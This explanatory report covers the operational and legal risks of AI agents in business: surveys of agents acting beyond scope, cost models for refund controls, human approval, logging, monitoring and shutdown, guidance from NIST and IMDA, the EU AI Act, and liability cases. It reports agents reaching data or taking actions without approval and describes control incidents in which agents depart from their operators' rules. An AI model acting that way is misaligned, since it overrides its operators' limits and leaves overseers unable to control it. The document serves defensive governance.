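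A larger survey, of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, appeared in October. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* reports that three in four organisations had experienced at least one AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year. About a quarter had seen an AI system connect to something without approval, and similar shares had seen one reach data it shouldn't have or take an unapproved action. The article quotes a vice-president of the security company Illumio but doesn't state who paid for the survey. Security vendors benefit when companies worry about their agents, which may affect the questions a vendor chooses for a survey and the results it promotes, even if the answers are accurate.

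The 65% and three-in-four figures are shares of organisations that had at least one incident, not failure rates per task. An organisation with one incident in a million tasks counts the same as one with an incident every day. The table shows the chance of an out-of-scope action per task that would result in 65% of organisations having at least one, assuming that every organisation completed the same number of tasks and that the chance was the same and independent for each task.

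| Tasks completed by each organisation | Chance of an out-of-scope action per task |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 96 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 9,500 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 950,000 |

The same survey result could therefore come from failure rates that differ by a factor of 10,000. Respondents also had to decide for themselves what counted as "outside its intended scope", which could mean anything from opening an unnecessary file to deleting a database.

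The surveys can also miss incidents, since people report only what they notice. In the October survey, 84% said they could see how AI systems access their data, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes. Suppose, for illustration, that every organisation had an incident. If the 49% all noticed theirs and half of the others did too, about 75% would report one, which matches the survey's figure. An organisation that improves its monitoring might therefore report more incidents even as its agents get safer.

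Many organisations seem to be confident that they have limited their agents' permissions when they haven't. In the August survey, 48.5% of respondents were very confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% set agents up with least-privilege access. About a third (34.2%) checked authorisation when an agent tried to act, while 37.6% relied on periodic reviews and 21.3% on standing permissions.

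The August survey calls the widening gap between what agents may do and what they need the "direct mechanism" behind the 65%. That is plausible, but these percentages can't establish it. A first step would be to compare incident rates at organisations that use least privilege with rates at those that don't, for similar numbers and kinds of task. Even then, organisations that use least privilege might also be better at noticing incidents, which would make it look less effective than it is.

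## How are the remaining risks controlled, and who answers for them?

Even an agent with narrow permissions and well-designed tools will sometimes refund the wrong customer. A company can respond to this risk in four ways:

- **Make the error less likely.** Software checks each refund before it goes out.
- **Limit the damage.** The agent can refund only small amounts.
- **Make the error reversible.** The payment system holds each refund for a day, so staff can still cancel it.
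- **Don't automate the task.** A person issues the refunds.

A company can combine these controls, but each has a cost, and one can make another a waste of money.

### What is each control worth?

Suppose an online shop's agent handles 10,000 requests a month. It issues a wrong refund in 0.5% of them, or 50 a month, and the shop loses $200 each time. The shop could add a check that catches 80% of the wrong refunds but sends 500 requests a month to staff, at $4 each. Or it could cap refunds at $50.

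| Controls | Lost on wrong refunds | Staff reviews | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Check | $2,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| Cap | $2,500 | $0 | $2,500 |
| Check and cap | $500 | $2,000 | $2,500 |

The check costs $2,000 a month and prevents 40 errors, or $50 per error. The cap reduces the cost of an error to $50, so with the cap in place the check only breaks even.

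These figures leave out customers who are owed more than $50. If staff have to handle those refunds at a cost of $4 each, the cap would be as expensive as the check at 375 such refunds a month.

The figures also leave out rare large losses. Suppose one request in 100,000 leads to a mistaken refund of $50,000. That would happen about once every ten months and add $5,000 to the average monthly loss. A check that caught 80% of these errors would reduce that to $1,000 a month, and the cap would reduce it to $5. A single $50,000 loss could also put a small shop out of business, a risk that the monthly average doesn't reflect.

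A cap on each refund doesn't limit how many refunds the agent issues. OpenAI recommends looking at an agent's *maximum completed effect*, the most serious outcome it can produce before someone else has to make a decision. If the shop's agent got stuck in a loop overnight and issued 1,000 refunds of $50, the shop would lose $50,000 despite the cap. The shop also needs a daily limit, and the payment system should enforce both limits.

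Holding refunds for a day could also help. If staff cancelled 60% of the wrong refunds in that time, losses would fall from $10,000 to $4,000 a month, not counting the cost of finding the errors. But every customer would wait longer, and someone who is about to receive a stranger's money has little reason to report it. Some errors, such as showing one customer's data to another, also cannot be reversed.

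If staff handled all 10,000 requests at $4 each, the shop would pay $40,000 a month, four times what the agent's mistakes cost. Assigning a task to staff instead of the agent makes more sense when the task is rare and a mistake would do severe damage. If 50 customers a month ask the shop to delete their accounts, staff can handle those requests for $200 a month.

Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *The Integrator Advantage*, advise smaller companies to start with frequent, digital tasks whose results are easy to verify and whose errors do limited harm. They advise against starting with hiring decisions, large payments or legal commitments. Their advice is sensible, but it comes from a literature review, and they haven't tested it in companies.

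### When does human approval work?

An agent can make a mistake without exceeding any of its fixed limits. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices a subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The agent is allowed to pay this supplier, and the amount is within its limit, but nobody has authorised a new contract. A person would probably notice the problem if the agent had to ask for approval first.

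Approval becomes less useful when an agent asks for it too often. NIST's *Back to the Future* warns of *consent fatigue*, in which people click "allow" just to keep the work moving. It compares this to an attack on login systems in which the attacker sends an employee repeated login requests until the employee approves one without thinking.

A high approval rate, such as the 93% that Tu and Tu report for Claude Code, doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. In the online shop, 99.5% of requests don't lead to a wrong refund, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly everything. The shop would learn more by adding known errors to the review queue, with payment switched off, and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they caught 40 out of 50, their true catch rate would probably be between 67% and 89%. This test could be part of the regular audits that IMDA recommends to check whether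 human oversight still works.

The shop's check makes reviewing easier because errors are more common among the requests it sends to staff. Of those 500 requests, 40 are wrong, or 8%, compared with 0.5% of all requests. The monthly cost is $4,000 only if staff catch all 40. If they catch half, it rises to $8,000. If they catch fewer than one in four, the check costs more than it saves.

According to OpenAI, reviewers should also see what the action would do, what it would affect and where the money or data is going, not just the name of a familiar service. For a refund, this would include the customer number, the amount, the receiving account and any other customer with the same name. These details should come directly from the company's records, not from the agent's description.

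The best reviewer depends on the likely error. The employee who asked for Alex Chen's refund knows which Alex Chen they meant, and a manager may not. But a manager is more likely to notice that the refund breaks company policy.

A person can approve an agent's whole plan at the start to reduce the number of approval prompts. NIST calls such a plan a "flight plan". Software then has to stop the agent if it departs from the plan. A payment late in a long plan may still need a new approval if the facts have changed.

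### Giving an agent more freedom in stages

Koch and Wellbrock describe three patterns that a company can adopt one after another. For the subscription company's refund agent, they might look like this:

| Pattern | What the agent may do | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Read-first | Search, compare and draft, but change nothing | Finds the payment and suggests a refund |
| Prepare-and-approve | Prepare an action for a person to confirm | Fills in the refund form |
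| Standard-case | Act alone in narrowly defined cases and pass on all others | Refunds the last payment, up to £40, if only one customer matches |

Koch and Wellbrock recommend the last pattern only after a company has stable measurements, but they don't say how good the results should be. Suppose staff review 2,000 refunds prepared by the agent and correct ten of them. The observed error rate is 0.5%, with a plausible range of about 0.3% to 0.9%. The true rate could be above that range, because staff can correct only the errors they notice. The company should also calculate the rate separately for the standard cases, since the agent will handle those alone.

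OpenAI recommends that before a company gives an agent more access or autonomy, it write down how the agent could fail, what can influence the agent's decisions and which actions need approval. The company should also confirm that it can still monitor the agent and recover from its errors.

### What should the log contain?

OpenAI's minimum log records who started a task, which agent carried it out, what it did, any approvals, and what changed as a result. It also includes the "relevant context". For the failures caused by an agent's surroundings, the most useful context is what the agent had read, with the time, the source and the version of each record. With this information, the company can tell apart the possible causes of a double refund:

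| What the log shows | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The agent read the account at 10:02, a colleague issued a refund at 10:03, and the agent issued another at 10:04 | Stale information |
| The agent issued a refund without reading the account | A missing check |
| The agent read the account, then sent the same refund twice after a timeout | A repeated call |

A log that copied everything an agent reads would contain a lot of personal data, so OpenAI recommends keeping references and details of decisions, and limiting the private content. But a reference to an earlier version of a record is useless if the database keeps only the latest one, so the log should then save the few values the decision depended on, such as a payment's status and amount.

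The agent must not be able to change its own log. In the NIST discussion paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) left open how to guarantee this. They also asked how a company can trace an action to the person who authorised it.

### Monitoring, stopping and recovery

Small random samples are a poor way to notice that an agent has become worse. If the online shop's staff recheck 200 requests a month, they would find, on average, one wrong refund at the normal rate and two if the rate doubled. But even at the normal rate, they would find two or more in about a quarter of months. The shop could instead have software compare all refunds with the original payments every night. This would catch double refunds and wrong amounts, but not a plausible refund to the wrong person, so the shop should also track complaints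 and how often staff overrule the agent.

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, a set of ten practices for handling incidents with highly capable agents, mainly during training and testing. US agencies now write "super intelligence" for AI because of an executive order. The document recommends drills and ways to block or stop an agent quickly. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, it also suggests *canaries*, decoys that reveal when an agent has gone somewhere it shouldn't. It recommends a shutdown policy for cases where the monitoring itself fails.

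Stopping an agent and withdrawing its access are separate steps, as OpenAI points out. Another service may still hold a valid token after the agent stops, and work already under way may continue after someone cancels a credential. For the subscription company, a full response might be:

1. Stop the agent's current tasks and block new ones.
2. Cancel its credentials, including any tokens it has passed to other services.
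3. Save the logs, the settings and the version of the model before anyone changes them.
4. List everything the agent changed since the fault began, including tasks that it left half finished.
5. Reverse the changes where possible, and inform the people affected.
6. Test the monitoring, the access limits and the means of stopping the agent before restarting it.

Half-finished tasks are easy to overlook. If the company stops the agent between a refund and a cancellation, Alex Chen gets the money back but the subscription still renews next month. Reversing a change can also cause new errors if other people have acted on it since, for example if a colleague has already corrected the refund by hand.

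### When the model, a tool or the data changes

Some changes that call for a new assessment come from outside the company. OpenAI gives the example of a connection to another service that can only read data today but, after an update, can also modify it. OpenAI recommends blocking new actions until the responsible person has reviewed them. Koch and Wellbrock's minimum list of what a company should manage also includes changes to prompts, models and sources of information.

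| Change | New risk | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The agent handles the same request differently | Tests with seeded faults, then a period of prepare-and-approve |
| Tool update | The agent gains an action it doesn't need | Review of access and tests of the new tool |
| New data source | Customers appear twice, or a field has a different meaning | Tests with duplicate names and outdated records |

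A company can run a new model alongside the old one and compare the actions they propose, while letting only the old one act. This test is inexpensive and uses real requests, but it won't show how the new model reacts to the results of its own actions, such as an error from the payment system.

### What current guidance recommends

NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) began in February with plans for voluntary guidelines, open protocols and research on agent identity. The discussion paper by Booth and colleagues belongs to a related project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). It covers agents inside companies and excludes agents from untrusted sources. For example, it would cover the subscription company's own agent but not a customer's agent that asks the company for a refund.

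The paper drew more than 600 responses, and NIST then published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). NIST says current standards and technology can't yet meet all ten, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. A practical guide with tested examples is due to follow, but NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still lists the project as open for comments. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement in a separate consultation on agent security that ordinary security principles still apply but need adapting.

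Singapore updated its governance framework for AI agents in May 2026. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the update added case studies and advice on agents supplied by other companies. The framework also recommends that companies divide responsibility internally and use contracts to settle who is responsible for what with suppliers, according to Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework*.

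| Guidance | Main recommendations for a company that uses agents | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's ten principles | A separate identity for each agent, traceable to whoever launched it; minimal, temporary access; a log the agent can't alter | Voluntary |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | Narrow access, monitoring, shutdown plans and incident reports | Voluntary, and mainly for developers and testers |
| IMDA | Limits set in advance, clear responsibilities, approval for high-stakes actions, testing and user training | Voluntary |
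| OpenAI | A named owner for each agent, access limited to the task, and incident drills | A supplier's advice |

The incident practices may not cover ordinary mistakes. They define a *control incident* as one in which an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's rules or controls. An unauthorised payment could qualify. A refund to the wrong Alex Chen probably wouldn't, because the company authorised the agent to make refunds and it only chose the wrong customer. The definition also excludes actions caused by prompt injection. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the test is whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. A company that counts only control incidents would miss many of the errors that cost it money.

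The practices also recommend informing affected parties, the government and, where appropriate, the public. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices still leave victims "dangerously exposed".

If a customer sues a company for negligence, the court must decide whether the company took reasonable care, and the customer's lawyers can cite published guidance, even if it is voluntary, as evidence of what careful companies do. National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) expects NIST's work on agents to be used this way, and notes that NIST's earlier voluntary framework for AI risk appeared in state laws and government purchasing requirements within 18 months. A company that ignores such guidance doesn't automatically break the law, but it may have to explain why its own approach was good enough.

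### High-risk agents under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding. It has no separate category for agents, so the duties depend mainly on what a system is for. An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products or, with some exceptions, if its purpose is on a list that includes screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. An agent that ranks job applicants would therefore normally be high-risk, while one that refunds subscriptions would not.

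The Act divides the duties between the *provider* and the *deployer*. The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer uses the system for its work.

| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk** | Manages risks throughout the system's life | Follows the provider's instructions and monitors the system |
| **Data** | Controls the quality of training and test data | Ensures that the input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative |
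| **Human oversight** | Designs the system so that people can oversee and stop it | Assigns trained people with the authority to do so |
| **Logs** | Builds in automatic logging | Keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |
| **Problems** | Corrects the system and reports serious incidents | Suspends use if the system poses a risk, and informs the provider and authorities |

A company that builds a hiring agent for its own use on another company's model is both the agent's provider and its deployer. A company that buys an agent can also become a provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to have written agreements with most suppliers of their tools and components, so that they get the information and access they need to comply.

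The deployer's duty on input data doesn't explicitly require the data to be current, but the EU's data protection law requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date.

The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, other laws, including those on data protection, consumer rights and discrimination, still apply.

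### What courts have decided

The best-known decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, didn't allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. The Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, which handles small claims, said this amounted to suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. It awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

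If a company is responsible for what its chatbot tells customers, it will struggle to deny responsibility for a cancellation its agent carries out. But the decision doesn't bind other courts. It also concerned only the customer and the airline, so it didn't settle whether the chatbot's developer should pay part of the damages.

*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether a software supplier can be directly liable. Derek Mobley claims that Workday's screening tools, which many employers use, discriminated against him. In July 2024, a federal court in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent in the legal sense, because the employers had delegated part of their hiring to it. The court did not decide whether any discrimination took place.

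In another dispute, Amazon sued Perplexity, which supplies an agent directly to the public, in November 2025 over how the agent identified itself on Amazon's systems, the National Law Review reports. None of these three cases settles who ultimately pays when an agent combines one company's model with another company's payment tool and refunds the wrong person.

### Who should be responsible?

The deployer is usually the strongest candidate to answer for the remaining risks. It chose the task, gave the agent access and benefits from the work. It can also set a refund limit or correct a duplicate customer record, which the model's developer cannot do. Customers know which company they dealt with but may not know whose model it uses. OpenAI also holds that whoever deploys an agent "remains responsible for the outcome", though it has an interest in that view because it sells models to deployers.

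But deployers can't inspect or retrain the model, and small companies have little power to negotiate. A supplier's contract may limit what deployers can recover. If deployers bear every loss, suppliers have less reason to fix faults that affect all their customers.

A tool provider can sometimes prevent an error much more cheaply than its customers can. Suppose a payment service doesn't accept request keys, so agents sometimes repeat refunds after a timeout. A workaround would cost 1,000 companies $2,000 each, or $2 million in total, while the payment service could add request keys for $100,000. Making the service responsible for duplicate refunds would give it a reason to add them. But it shouldn't be responsible for a valid refund that the agent sent to the wrong customer, because it can't know which customer the employee meant.

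Holding the model developer responsible is most justified when the same model makes the same mistake for many customers despite clear instructions and accurate records. Only the developer can change the model, and it can spread the cost of doing so across all its customers. It also has test results that others don't. But developers can't foresee every task, and they might withdraw useful models if they had to pay for every misuse.

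New EU product liability rules partly address this. They apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, cover software, and don't require the injured person to prove negligence. The maker of a defective component, which could include a model, can also be liable. The rules cover injury, damaged property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses, and only individuals can claim. Someone whose family photos were deleted by a defective agent might have a claim, but a company whose agent paid a wrong refund would not.

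In most cases, it seems best for the deployer to compensate the customer first and then recover the money from a supplier whose fault contributed to the loss. To recover it, the deployer needs evidence of what the agent read, what the model produced and what the tool received. It can't rely on repeating the task later, because the model may act differently or the supplier may have replaced it.
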